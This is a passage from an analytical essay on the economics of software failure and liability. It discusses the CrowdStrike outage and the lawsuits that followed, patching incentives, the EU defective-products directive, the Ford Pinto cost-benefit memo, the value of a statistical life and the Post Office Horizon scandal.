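The total harm still depends on how many people use the program. If it has a million users and one in a thousand loses $5 to the crash each day, the harm over 20 days is $100,000. With a thousand users, it is $100. A firm with more users has more reason to test pasting before release, although it also gains more from releasing early. Saving users' work automatically would reduce the loss from this crash and from undiscovered ones, and might be a better use of the money than looking for one more bug.

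### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows to detect attacks. On July 19, 2024, it sent its customers an update to help the software recognize new threats. The update was built for a different number of inputs than the installed program, and the mismatch crashed the computers. An automatic check should have rejected the update but had a bug. Microsoft estimated that the crash affected 8.5 million machines.

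CrowdStrike noticed the failure almost immediately and withdrew the update after 78 minutes. That would be an excellent response for most software, but many of the crashed machines could not start up properly to receive a correction, so staff had to repair them by hand, often one at a time. Meanwhile, airlines canceled flights and hospitals postponed appointments.

Parametrix, a company that insures against cloud outages, put the direct losses from the CrowdStrike outage at $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. It expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of that. The estimate leaves out smaller firms, organizations in other countries and stranded passengers. Delta Air Lines put its own losses at about $500 million and later sued CrowdStrike. So, at least at first, the costs fell mostly on CrowdStrike's customers and the people they served.

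Better testing could have caught the mistake, but so could a slower release. Suppose CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of its customers' machines and waited an hour. If losses were proportional to the number of machines, the $5.4 billion loss would have been $54 million, and everyone else would have been protected an hour later. CrowdStrike adopted staged releases for these updates after the outage. Staged releases keep the main advantage of learning from real use while limiting how much harm a mistake can do before anyone notices it.

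### Security flaws that users have not patched

An ordinary bug causes about as many failures after its discovery as before, but a security flaw can become much more dangerous once people know about it, because attackers can look for machines that don't yet have the patch. Li and Paxson (2018), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, describe administrators and users as on a "patch treadmill", constantly installing fixes for newly discovered flaws.

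In March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for a serious flaw in Windows. Two months later, the WannaCry attack spread through machines that lacked the patch and caused billions of dollars in losses. In June, the NotPetya attack used the same flaw among other methods. It forced the shipping company Maersk to halt operations at 76 port terminals and cost the company between $200 million and $300 million. The patch worked, but it had not reached enough machines before the attacks.

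Users understandably put off updates, which can interrupt work or, if faulty, stop it altogether, as happened in the CrowdStrike outage. But attackers can use an unpatched machine against other people, so its owner doesn't bear all the harm from waiting. *Market Segmentation and Software Security* argues that giving users a free choice about security updates provides poor incentives. It studies a market in which vendors charge for that choice and give a discount to customers who accept automatic updates.

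Automatic updates would have stopped much of WannaCry, but they also allowed CrowdStrike's mistake to reach millions of machines at once. A staged release over a few hours is a reasonable compromise when attacks are likely to begin weeks later, but it becomes riskier as attackers get faster.

Attackers were already getting faster before AI systems could have made much difference. The security company Mandiant calculated that the average time between a patch and an attack on the flaw it fixes fell from 32 days in 2021 and 2022 to five days in 2023. If half of the machines still unpatched got the fix every ten days, 11% would still be exposed after 32 days and 71% after five.

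Attackers could shorten this interval further by using AI systems that find vulnerabilities. Vendors can use the same systems to find flaws and write patches, but other steps may not speed up as much. Open-source maintainers still have to review each fix, and a hospital still has to find a safe time to restart its machines. If attackers speed up more than the people installing patches, repairing security flaws after release becomes a poorer substitute for finding them earlier. These systems also make it cheaper for vendors to search for flaws before release, which is another reason to do more of the searching then.

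## Whether the developer pays for the harm

A vendor has a reason to use better tools for finding flaws only if it loses something when flaws get through. The level of effort that minimizes the vendor's own costs (the private optimum) is the same as the level that minimizes total costs to everyone (the social optimum) if the vendor pays for all the harm its software does.

### A firm that bears a tenth of the loss

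On the first returns curve from the earlier worked example, if a failure would cost society $1,000 million, the social optimum is to spend $9.2 million on assurance, which leaves a 0.2% chance of failure. If the firm would lose only a tenth of the $1,000 million, through damages, lost sales and its own repairs, it will behave as though a failure cost $100 million and spend $4.6 million. That leaves a 2% chance of failure, ten times the chance at the social optimum. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

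| Share of the harm the firm bears | Effort | Chance of failure | Expected harm | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.2 | 0.2% | 2 | 11.2 |
| 50% | 7.8 | 0.4% | 4 | 11.8 |
| 10% | 4.6 | 2% | 20 | 24.6 |
| 1% | 0 | 20% | 200 | 200 |

The firm in the third row has no financial reason to spend more on assurance. Spending another $4.6 million would lower its own expected loss by $1.8 million, leaving it $2.8 million worse off, although society as a whole would gain $13.4 million.

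The cost to society depends heavily on how much of the harm the firm bears. A firm that bears half of it costs society only $0.6 million more than one that bears all of it, so the third premise can be somewhat false without much damage to the argument. The shape of the curve also matters. On the second curve, a firm that bears a tenth of the loss leaves a failure about three times as likely as it should be, rather than ten times as on the first.

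### What customers know about quality

A firm can bear its customers' losses without paying damages. Suppose crashes in one accounting program will cost a typical customer $30 a year, and crashes in its rival only $10. A customer who knows this will pay up to $20 a year more for the rival, so the maker of the worse program bears the extra $20 through a lower price. In such a market, a license can disclaim all responsibility without doing harm. A hospital that wants more assurance can pay for it, and a design studio with good backups can buy the cheaper product.

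This depends on customers being able to judge quality. If they can't, the result may be the kind of market George Akerlof analyzed in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Suppose a carefully made program costs $80 per customer to produce and is worth $100 to each, while a careless one costs $30 and is worth $40. Half the programs on sale are careful, but customers can't tell which. They will then pay at most $70, the average value, so the careful makers lose at least $10 on every sale and leave the market. Once customers realize that only careless programs remain, they will pay no more than $40. They end up with the careless program, which produces a gain of $10 per customer, instead of the careful one, which would have produced $20.

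Sellers of used cars get around this problem with warranties, which cost less to offer on a good car than on a bad one, but software licenses usually disclaim warranties. Independent certificates could also help, but only if they reflect the software's quality. The National Research Council found no evidence that Common Criteria certificates do.

Customers find security especially hard to judge because a program with a serious hole works normally until someone attacks it. In 2001, Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* that perverse incentives cause insecurity at least as much as a lack of technical measures, which was the common explanation. Anderson and Moore later wrote in *The Economics of Information Security* that incentives are becoming as important to a system's dependability as its technical design, because the people who build and run the parts of a modern system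 have different interests.

### Harm to people who are not customers

Well-informed customers would still not pay to protect strangers. An attacker who takes over a home router may use it to flood a company's website with traffic, and the router's owner may never notice. If a safer router would save its owner $1 and save strangers $9, the owner will pay only $1 extra. Its maker then faces the same incentives as the firm that bears a tenth of the loss. According to the *Economics and Security Resource Page*, the economist Hal Varian traced problems as different as bank fraud and these floods to weak incentives for the people who could prevent them.

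The firm also avoids paying for some losses because each one is small. The drawing program in the previous section cost its users $100,000 in 20 days, but only $5 per crash. Nobody hires a lawyer over $5, and many people would not change programs either.

Some victims never learn that software harmed them, as may have happened with the missed screenings and altered gene names in the previous section. The maker then loses no sales and faces no lawsuits, at least until someone finds the cause.

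### How liability is meant to close the gap

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. If every victim recovers damages equal to the harm, the firm in the example faces the full $1,000 million and spends $9.2 million out of self-interest. A major advantage of this solution is that the court only has to measure the harm after it happens, while the firm, which knows its own software best, works out how to prevent it.

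That description fits strict liability, under which the firm pays whenever a defect in its product does harm, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule such as Hand's, it pays only if it took too little care. Suppose a court correctly requires the firm to spend $9.2 million on assurance. The firm will comply, because if it spent less it would also be liable for the harm, and its expected total cost would be at least $11.2 million. Both rules therefore lead the firm to spend the same amount. But under the negligence rule, the court must know the returns curve to set the right requirement, and the victims bear the remaining $2 million of expected harm.

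This difference can affect whether the firm releases the system. If the firm can charge the full $10 million that the system is worth to everyone who gains from it, it will still abandon the system under strict liability, because assurance and expected damages total $11.2 million. Under negligence, it spends $9.2 million, owes nothing if the system fails, and keeps $0.8 million, so it releases the system and society loses $1.2 million.

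Under strict liability, a customer who expects full compensation has less reason to keep backups or install updates. Courts can counter this by reducing a careless victim's damages, but they then have to judge the victim's precautions as well.

### Why damages fall short of the harm

Often a firm may not pay for all the harm it causes, because some victims don't sue or because it may win in court. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, two economists who study law, argued in *Punitive Damages* (1998) that damages should therefore equal the harm divided by the probability that the firm will have to pay. If a firm has a one in four chance of having to pay for $1,000 million of harm, the court should award $4,000 million when it finds the firm liable. The firm's expected payment is then $1,000 million, which equals the harm.

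To use this formula, a court has to estimate how many similar failures never reach court, which is hard to infer from the cases that do. The formula also doesn't justify extra damages when everyone can trace a failure to its source. For example, CrowdStrike had no realistic chance of hiding what had crashed the machines.

Contracts and tort law, which covers wrongs outside contracts, can leave a victim with nothing even when the cause is obvious. Software licenses commonly limit what a customer can recover, often to about what the customer paid. A customer might try to avoid the limit by suing in tort, but American courts often refuse tort claims for purely financial losses, where nobody was injured and nothing was physically damaged. That leaves the customer with a claim under the contract, where the limit applies.

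Decent arguments support this refusal. A business customer could have bargained for better terms, and a single mistake might otherwise expose a firm to claims from an almost unlimited number of people. A victim's financial loss can also be larger than society's. When an airline cancels flights, some of its passengers pay other airlines instead, so competitors gain part of what it loses. A vendor that had to pay for all the lost revenue might therefore spend too much on assurance. The refusal is harder to defend when the claimant had no contract with the vendor and no chance to negotiate one.

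Finally, a firm can't pay more than it has. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyzes judgment-proof parties, whose assets and insurance are too small to cover the damages they owe. Suppose a firm with $100 million in assets makes the system whose failure would cost $1 billion. It spends $4.6 million on assurance, because the most it can lose is $100 million. If the failure would cost $10 billion, the social optimum rises to $13.8 million, but the firm still spends $4.6 million. That leaves a 2% chance of failure instead of the optimal 0.02%, and higher damages wouldn't change what the firm spends. Such a firm also has little reason to buy insurance, because the insurance would mostly protect other people.

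Shavell found that a negligence rule can work better here than strict liability. Suppose the law requires a firm to spend $9.2 million on assurance for the $1,000 million risk. A firm that meets the requirement is not liable for a failure, and on the first curve, meeting it is the cheapest option for a firm with more than about $370 million to lose. Under strict liability, a firm owes damages for any failure, but one with $370 million would spend only $7.2 million on assurance because it could not pay those damages in full. A firm with less than $370 million would spend less than the required $9.2 million under either rule.

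### The lawsuits over the CrowdStrike outage

The 2024 CrowdStrike outage is a good test of how much a software firm pays for the harm it causes, because the mistake was plain and the losses were large. Reuters' *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026) reports that the firm's shares initially fell 32% in 11 days. This erased $25 billion of market value, more than four times Parametrix's $5.4 billion estimate of direct losses.

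A fall in the share price may not give such a firm all the incentive it needs, although someone could reasonably argue that it does. The fall reflects what investors fear, including lawsuits and lost customers, and the price can recover if those fears turn out to be exaggerated. Investors also react to failures they can see. An outage that put blue screens in airports around the world is little evidence of what a firm loses from a flaw that nobody traces to it.

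Airline passengers sued CrowdStrike over their delayed and cancelled flights. Judge Robert Pitman dismissed the case in June 2025, ruling that the Airline Deregulation Act overrode their claims. Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage* says the ruling effectively shielded the firm from consumer lawsuits over disruption at organizations that use its software. The passengers appealed.

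CrowdStrike's shareholders also sued, citing former employees to allege that the firm had no test plans or quality assurance team and that its executives put speed above everything else. Pitman dismissed the case in January 2026 but allowed the shareholders to try to amend it. They had sued under a law against defrauding investors, so they had to show that CrowdStrike meant to deceive them, and he found that they had not shown this. Bad management alone would not support the claim, so a firm can win such a case without showing that its testing was adequate.

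Delta's suit comes closest to addressing whether CrowdStrike took enough care. The airline says it canceled 7,000 flights because of the outage. In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe, of a Georgia state court, allowed it to try to prove gross negligence. AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* quotes her reasoning, which relied on Delta's allegation that testing the update on a single computer would have exposed the error. In Hand's terms, the burden of that precaution was close to zero and the loss was very large. Ellerbe did not decide whether the allegation was true.

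Reports differ on how much of the case can proceed. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) says Delta can pursue much of it. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* says the judge dismissed the most serious allegations, including fraud and product liability, and that the contract will probably cap any damages. The cap could matter more than the verdict, because if it limited Delta to $10 million, CrowdStrike would pay 2% of the $500 million Delta says it lost. On the first curve, a firm that expects to bear 2% of a $1,000 million loss spends $1.4 million on assurance instead of $9.2 million.

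CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta's slow recovery on its outdated systems and its refusal of their help, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. If they are right, CrowdStrike should not pay for the whole loss even in theory, because Delta could have prevented part of it more cheaply than CrowdStrike could. Delta's lawsuit was still pending in January 2026, a year and a half after the outage.

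Some victims may have recovered their losses elsewhere. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that an insurer in a dispute with United Airlines told an Illinois federal court that third parties had already fully compensated the airline for its claimed losses. The insurer has an obvious interest in making that claim. Compensation gives the vendor a reason to take more care only if the vendor pays it.

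### The European directive on defective products

The European Union has chosen to make software firms strictly liable for some kinds of harm. Its *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's machine or over a network, and explicitly includes AI systems. A victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

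The directive deals directly with several reasons why software firms have paid too little:

- License terms can't limit what a firm owes to an injured person, and national laws can't cap it.
- A firm remains liable for defects in its updates, and for failing to supply updates that safety requires.
- An attacker's part in the damage doesn't reduce the firm's liability, although a victim who carelessly failed to install an update may recover less.
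- Courts can order a firm to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a claim excessively difficult to prove, a victim need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The firm can then try to rebut the presumption.

These rules weaken the case for releasing early and fixing later, at least where a failure could injure someone. A patch helps the people it reaches in time, but the firm still has to pay for earlier injuries.

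Much of the cost of software failure falls outside the directive, however. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, or loss of data not used professionally. They can't claim for purely financial losses or breaches of privacy. Delta could not have used the directive to recover its $500 million, but a patient whose condition worsened because a faulty update shut down a hospital's equipment might have a claim.

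A firm is also not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless a country has removed this defense. The test is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the firm knew, so fewer defects should qualify as tools for finding flaws improve. Claims normally expire ten years after the product goes on the market. That would leave victims very little time to claim for a fault like the one in the British screening program, which went unnoticed for nine years, but the directive allows 25 years when an injury is slow to appear.

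The judgment-proof problem also remains. If the liable firm is insolvent, member states may compensate victims through a special fund, but they don't have to. Such a fund would help the victims but wouldn't give the firm any more reason to prevent the harm.

The directive covers products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. The first published version said December 9, until the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected it in May. Each country has to write the rules into its own law, and many have been slow. In the autumn of 2026, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) reported that only Hungary and Croatia had finished. Twelve more countries had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. Germany then published its act on October 27, according to A&O Shearman's *New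 Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). In early December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had still not published a draft, although its government said it would meet the deadline.

These delays matter because a victim generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private firm. In a country that misses the deadline, someone injured by new software may have to rely on the old national law until the new one passes.

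Britain may also bring software and AI systems under strict product liability. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, opened a consultation about this on October 8, 2026. The Commission expects to finish its report in late 2027, and the government will then decide whether to legislate.

### The American proposal for software liability

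The Biden administration's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023) proposed a law to make software vendors liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions. The law would have stopped vendors with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract, and given a safe harbor from liability to firms that followed recognized practices for secure development. Congress had not passed such a law when the administration left office.

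Supporters of liability argue that vendors can prevent flaws far more cheaply than millions of customers can defend against them. Opponents worry that liability would discourage new products and burden small firms. They also doubt that courts can define reasonable care in software, and this objection has some merit because the evidence about which practices reduce failures is poor.

A safe harbor would make the law more predictable. But once a firm has done everything on the list of required practices, further assurance no longer reduces its liability, so it may give little attention to flaws the list doesn't cover. Safety standards that specify the required work have the same weakness. A safe harbor is useful to the extent that the listed practices prevent harm.

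### Liability compared with rules set in advance

A safe harbor combines two ways of controlling risk, paying for harm afterwards and meeting a standard beforehand. Shavell compared them in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), and identified four considerations that should decide between them:

1. Who knows more about the risk and the cost of reducing it. This usually favors liability, because firms know their own products better than regulators do.
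2. Whether the firm could pay for the harm. If it couldn't, regulation is better.
3. Whether the firm might escape a lawsuit. If so, regulation is again better.
4. What each system costs to run. Liability tends to be cheaper, because most products never lead to a lawsuit, whereas a regulator has to check firms whether or not they do harm.

In an extension of the worked example, a regulator supervises two firms whose failures would cost $100 million and $1,000 million. The best amounts for them to spend on assurance are $4.6 million and $9.2 million, but the regulator can't tell the firms apart and requires $6.9 million from both. The first firm overspends, the second underspends, and society is about $3 million worse off than if each spent the best amount. If each firm is instead liable for a tenth of the harm it causes, the first spends nothing, the second spends $4.6 million, and society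 is $26.8 million worse off. Liability does better than the single requirement only if the firms pay for more than about 36% of the harm they cause.

The example favors regulation by assuming that the required work reduces risk as much per dollar as work the firm would have chosen, which may not be true of software. Even so, it suggests why aviation relies on certification before flight. Unlike a maker of drawing programs, which can easily pay for lost drawings, a maker of flight controls could not pay for every crash its software might cause over several decades.

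Shavell thought society could use regulation and liability together. A regulator can set a minimum standard for firms that could not pay damages in full or are unlikely to be sued, while liability gives other firms a reason to do more when they know of a danger the standard does not cover. This works only if meeting the standard does not fully excuse a firm from liability.

### Whether liability makes firms more careful

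Polinsky and Shavell later questioned whether product liability is worth having for many products in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010). They argued that the makers of widely sold products already have strong reasons to make them safe, since customers hear about dangerous products and regulators set standards. They also estimated that every dollar a victim receives through a lawsuit costs about another dollar in legal and administrative expenses.

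Their argument fits the table at the start of this section. Suppose the market already makes a firm bear half the harm, and liability adds the other half. Society gains $0.6 million from the firm's extra care. But the firm pays an expected $1 million in damages, and they estimate that legal costs add another $1 million, so the lawsuits cost more than they save. If the market makes the firm bear only a tenth of the harm and liability adds the rest, society gains $13.4 million and the legal costs are $1.8 million, so liability is well worth having.

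Polinsky and Shavell also reviewed studies of private aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine, and concluded that liability had not noticeably made them safer. This is evidence against assuming that lawsuits make products safer, but all three products already had regulators, and their failures often cause visible injuries. Most software has no safety regulator, and its buyers often can't tell a secure product from an insecure one. Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning therefore supports liability more strongly for software than for cars. John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky objected in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010) that lawsuits also let injured people hold a manufacturer to account, a benefit that accident rates don't measure.

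The most relevant evidence about computer systems comes from cash machines. In *Security Economics*, Anderson (2012) cites his 1993 paper, which noted that liability for fraud differed between Britain and the United States. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, an American bank had to prove the customer wrong, while a British customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was nearly impossible. According to the *Economics and Security Resource Page*, banks in countries with strong customer rights suffered less fraud because they couldn't dismiss complaints and so took more care. Anderson adds that American banks spent less on security than European ones, but spent the money more effectively.

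Liability can affect what assurance money is spent on, while the economic argument mainly considers how much to spend. Banks that could dismiss complaints had little reason to find out whether their security worked, so they could spend a lot of money on the wrong things. Liability gave the American banks a reason to investigate the complaints.

The comparison covers only a few countries, which differed in other ways, such as how much card crime they had. Banks were also unusually well placed to respond to liability, because frauds happened often enough for a bank to see whether a new precaution was working, and the bank could afford to pay for each fraud. A firm whose software might fail once in 30 years, and bankrupt it, gets no such feedback and can't pay for the harm. The banks' experience is therefore weak evidence that liability would make such a firm more careful.

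## Whether harm to some people may be traced in money and traded against savings to others

Even when the developer pays for all the harm, the economic rule depends on its last premise, that harm to some people may be priced and set against savings to others. The most notorious calculation based on this premise appears in a 1973 memorandum by the carmaker Ford.

### The Ford Pinto memorandum

Ford's analysts compared the cost of reducing fuel leaks after a crash with the monetary value of the harm the leaks would do. Mother Jones' *11 vs burn death* (1977) reprints the figures. The change would cost $11 per vehicle on 11 million cars and 1.5 million light trucks, or $137.5 million. Ford expected it to prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burn injuries and the burning of 2,100 vehicles. At $200,000 per death, $67,000 per injury and $700 per vehicle, the benefit came to $49.5 million. The arithmetic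 is correct, and at those values the change would cost more than it saved.

The memo became famous through an article about the Pinto, a small Ford whose fuel tank could catch fire when another vehicle hit it from behind. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) said Ford had put off cheap improvements for eight years because a cost-benefit analysis showed they would not be profitable. Gary Schwartz, a law professor, corrected this account in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford had prepared the analysis in response to a federal safety rule that regulators were considering, and it covered fires after rollovers in American vehicles generally, not rear-end collisions in the Pinto. The memo counts 12.5 million vehicles, while Mother Jones put the number of Pintos on the road at a little over two million, which supports Schwartz's account.

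So the memo is poor evidence of why Ford built the Pinto as it did, though Schwartz's correction doesn't show that the car was well designed. The memo is still an example of a company putting a price on deaths to decide what a safety measure was worth.

Sources disagree about where the $200,000 came from. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, says that Ford used the amount courts typically awarded to a victim's family, while Leigey and Stelzmiller (2022) attribute it to the federal safety agency. A teaching handout from AGSM, an Australian business school, breaks down a total of $200,725, which includes $10,000 for the victim's pain and suffering and $900 for the funeral. Most of the rest is for lost earnings. On either account, the figure measures what other people lose when someone dies and leaves out almost everything the victim loses.

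### The memo with a higher value of life

Economists now usually start from what people will pay, or accept, for a small change in their own risk of death. In Viscusi's example, workers receive an extra $910 a year for jobs that carry a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death. A group of 10,000 such workers receives $9.1 million in total, and one of them can be expected to die. This total is called the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation was using that figure when Viscusi wrote, and based it on studies of wages. Each worker has accepted a small risk for $910, which is different from agreeing to die for $9.1 million.

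Suppose the value of a statistical life is $10 million today. Prices have risen about sevenfold since 1973, so that is about $1.4 million in the memo's dollars. If nothing else in the memo changes, the benefit rises to $265.5 million, almost twice the cost, which reverses the memo's conclusion.

| Value per death (1973 dollars) | Value per serious burn | Benefit ($ million) | Cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
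| $200,000 | $67,000 | 49.5 | 137.5 |
| $700,000 | $67,000 | 139.5 | 137.5 |
| $700,000 | $234,500 | 169.7 | 137.5 |
| $1,400,000 | $67,000 | 265.5 | 137.5 |

The middle rows account for Americans being poorer in 1973, when they would have paid less for safety. If real incomes have doubled since then, and the value of a statistical life has risen in proportion, the right figure for 1973 was about $700,000. At that figure, the benefits of the change barely exceed its cost. But Ford probably also set too low a value on a serious burn, and raising it in the same proportion makes the change clearly worthwhile.

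People who object only that Ford valued life too low should therefore be satisfied with a higher number, but others object to using any number. Both complaints came up after a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages in 1999 over a fire in a Chevrolet Malibu. In 1973 a GM engineer had valued each death at $200,000 and concluded that preventing all fuel fires was worth $2.20 per new car. The plaintiffs said that moving the tank would have cost $8.59. Viscusi recalculated the benefit at $7 million per life and got $77 per car, so a higher value would have reversed the result of GM's analysis too. Jurors told reporters that the company had valued life too lightly, which is an objection to the amount. But one of them also said, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them," and a higher amount would not have answered that objection.

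### How mock jurors treated the calculation

Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested how people judge companies that weigh costs against lives. Almost 500 people eligible for jury service each considered one version of a case about a fatal defect in a car. In the versions described here, the company did not spend $40 million on a safer electrical system that would have prevented ten expected deaths, at $4 million per life and $400 per car. A court had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation, and the participants had to decide whether to add punitive damages. A second study, published in 2002, tested two more versions on 206 people.

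| What the company did | Share favoring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis using $800,000 per life | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis using $3 million per life | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by a staff engineer, not used in the decision | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an explanation of how such studies had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

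The federal road safety agency used the $3 million figure at the time. A company that followed the government's method and correctly found that the change failed the test faced a median award ten times that faced by a company that hadn't done the analysis.

This may partly reflect a reasonable judgment that knowingly leaving a danger in place is worse than failing to notice it. But that judgment can't explain why the award nearly tripled when the company put a higher value on life, since the company knew about the danger in both versions. Viscusi suggests that jurors treated the company's figure as a starting point and felt they had to exceed it for the penalty to have any effect. In the last version, the company said it had spent money on other changes that might save more lives at less cost. The median award then fell back to $1 million, which suggests that people object less to the comparison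 when the savings go to other safety measures.

A survey is an imperfect guide to what a jury would do after hearing witnesses and deliberating. The participants may also have known stories like the Pinto's, and MacCoun replied in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* that Viscusi's result should surprise nobody after that controversy. Nor does people's dislike of a calculation make it wrong. If real juries react as the participants did, however, a firm has a reason not to write down what it expects its failures to cost, and without that estimate it can't apply the economic rule.

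Viscusi thinks fear of juries kept General Motors from weighing the cost of a recall against the lives it could save. By 2007 GM knew that a faulty ignition switch could cut a car's power and disable its airbags, and it estimated that a recall would cost $100 million. It didn't begin the recall until 2014. GM told staff to avoid words such as "defect" and "safety" in reports, and its later investigation mentioned no study of how many lives the defect might take. Valued at $9.1 million each, the 13 deaths that GM first acknowledged come to $118 million, more than the cost of the recall. The administrator of GM's compensation fund later certified 50 death claims, which come to $455 million. Viscusi concedes that nobody has shown that fear of juries was the reason for GM's conduct. The comparison also relies on hindsight, because GM could not have known the number of deaths in 2007.

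### The case for adding up

The trade is easiest to defend when the people who bear the risk also receive the savings. In Ford's memo, the chance that a fire of this kind would kill someone in a given vehicle was about 1 in 69,000, and removing that risk would have added $11 to the price. A well-informed buyer could reasonably pay the $11 or accept the risk. The introduction to *Corporate Risk Analysis* points out that people make such choices constantly. Many buy cars with side airbags, but few buy something as heavy as a Hummer.

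The same reasoning applies to a lifetime of purchases. Suppose that 500 products each omit a precaution that would cost every buyer $30 and save each of them $20 in expected losses. Someone who buys all 500 is $5,000 better off on average. A few buyers will suffer serious harm, but before anyone knew who they would be, each of them had reason to prefer the cheaper products. This argument holds as long as the risks are spread fairly evenly. It doesn't apply to someone who is exposed to risk by living beside the factory but doesn't buy its products.

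Declining to put a price on life doesn't avoid the trade either. Suppose a hospital group says that life is beyond price, then spends $50 million on software repairs that prevent one death per $2 million and another $50 million on repairs that prevent one death per $50 million. Together, these prevent 26 deaths. Spending all $100 million on the first kind would prevent 50, if there were enough of that work to do. By turning down more of the first kind to pay for the second, the group has unknowingly put two very different prices on a life, and 24 more people die than if it had spent everything on the first.

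Spending on one danger can also leave less to spend on others. Viscusi cites an example from Stephen Breyer, a Supreme Court justice, of a rule that would cost $100 billion and save ten lives a year for 40 years, or $250 million per life. If other measures could save a life for every $9.1 million, the same money would save almost 11,000 people instead of 400. Anyone who defends the rule because those 400 lives are priceless would have to justify not saving the larger number.

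This argument is strong when the safety budget is fixed. It is weaker for a private firm, which may use what it saves to pay dividends or lower its prices. Some people then lose protection for the convenience of others, and no lives are saved in exchange.

### Compensation, consent and income

A program's total benefits can exceed its total costs even though some people end up much worse off. Economists call such a change a Kaldor-Hicks improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be ahead, whether or not they actually do.

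Suppose a vendor skips some testing and saves a million customers $20 each. A resulting security flaw costs 100 strangers $100,000 each. The customers gain $20 million and the strangers lose $10 million, so society is $10 million ahead. If each customer gave up $10 to repay the strangers, the strangers would lose nothing and every customer would still gain. The total gain is the same without the payment, but 100 people have each lost $100,000 so that others could have slightly cheaper software. Defenders of adding up gains and losses in this way often reply that taxes and welfare payments can correct the distribution later, but governments seldom identify and repay the people who lost from a particular decision.

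Some losses also can't be repaid. Damages for wrongful death are mainly meant to replace the dead person's income for the family, but the person who died receives nothing. Viscusi accepts that life and health are irreplaceable, and that this defeats attempts to compensate people afterwards for risks they didn't choose. A payment made in advance is different because the workers who receive an extra $910 can spend it while they are alive, and those who think it too little can look for another job.

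Choice also matters because people differ in how much money they would need to accept a risk. Some studies put the value of a statistical life above $20 million for the most cautious workers. These people tend to avoid dangerous jobs, but they cannot choose to avoid a hidden software fault, so a calculation based on the average undervalues what they lose.

People also want much more money to accept a new risk than they would pay to remove an existing one. In a study Viscusi worked on, shoppers would pay an extra $1.04 for a bottle of insecticide that reduced the risk of injury by 5 in 10,000. The researchers then offered a discount on a bottle that increased the risk by 1 in 10,000. About 77% of the shoppers refused to buy it, and the others wanted $2.86 off. Even those willing to buy it wanted nearly 14 times as much per unit of added risk as they had offered to pay per unit of reduced risk.

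This gap raises the question of whether people have a right not to have a danger imposed on them. If they do, a developer should ask what they would accept to give up that right, and for some of them no sum may be enough. If they don't, it is fairer to ask what they would pay for protection. Viscusi thinks the gap should count only if it reflects a real loss rather than an exaggerated fear of new risks, and he would otherwise keep the ordinary value of a statistical life. He seems right about exaggerated fear, but surveys of prices cannot settle whether the developer may impose the risk in the first place.

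How much people will pay for safety depends on how much money they have. Suppose a fault in hospital software will kill ten patients unless the vendor spends $50 million on repairs. At $10 million per life, the repair is worth $100 million, so the vendor should make it. In a country where people earn a fifth as much and will pay a fifth as much for safety, the repair is worth only $20 million, so by the same calculation the vendor should leave the fault alone.

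Government agencies usually avoid putting a lower value on harm to poorer people within one country by using a single figure for everyone. When the people at risk pay for the protection themselves, a single figure may force poorer customers to buy more safety than they want and go without something they need more. This drawback disappears when the savings from doing less assurance go to a distant vendor. Poor patients then bear the danger, and a figure based on income would put a lower cost on it because they are poor.

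### The Post Office Horizon scandal

Horizon is an accounting system that Fujitsu developed for Britain's post offices. Bugs made branch accounts show shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office held the subpostmasters who ran the branches responsible and accused many of them of theft or false accounting.

The public inquiry into the Post Office scandal published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* reports that the inquiry found about 1,000 people were prosecuted and convicted during the period it examined. The inquiry heard from 59 people who had contemplated suicide because of their treatment, and its chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, saw a real possibility that the scandal had contributed to 13 suicides.

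Parliament quashed convictions in bulk in 2024. By early 2026 the Ministry of Justice had identified 611 under that law, according to The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026). The Scottish Government's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences (Scotland) Act 2024 implementation* lists another 64 under Scotland's separate law. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* reports that £1,731 million in compensation had been paid to over 14,000 people by September 30, 2026, with 87% of claims settled.

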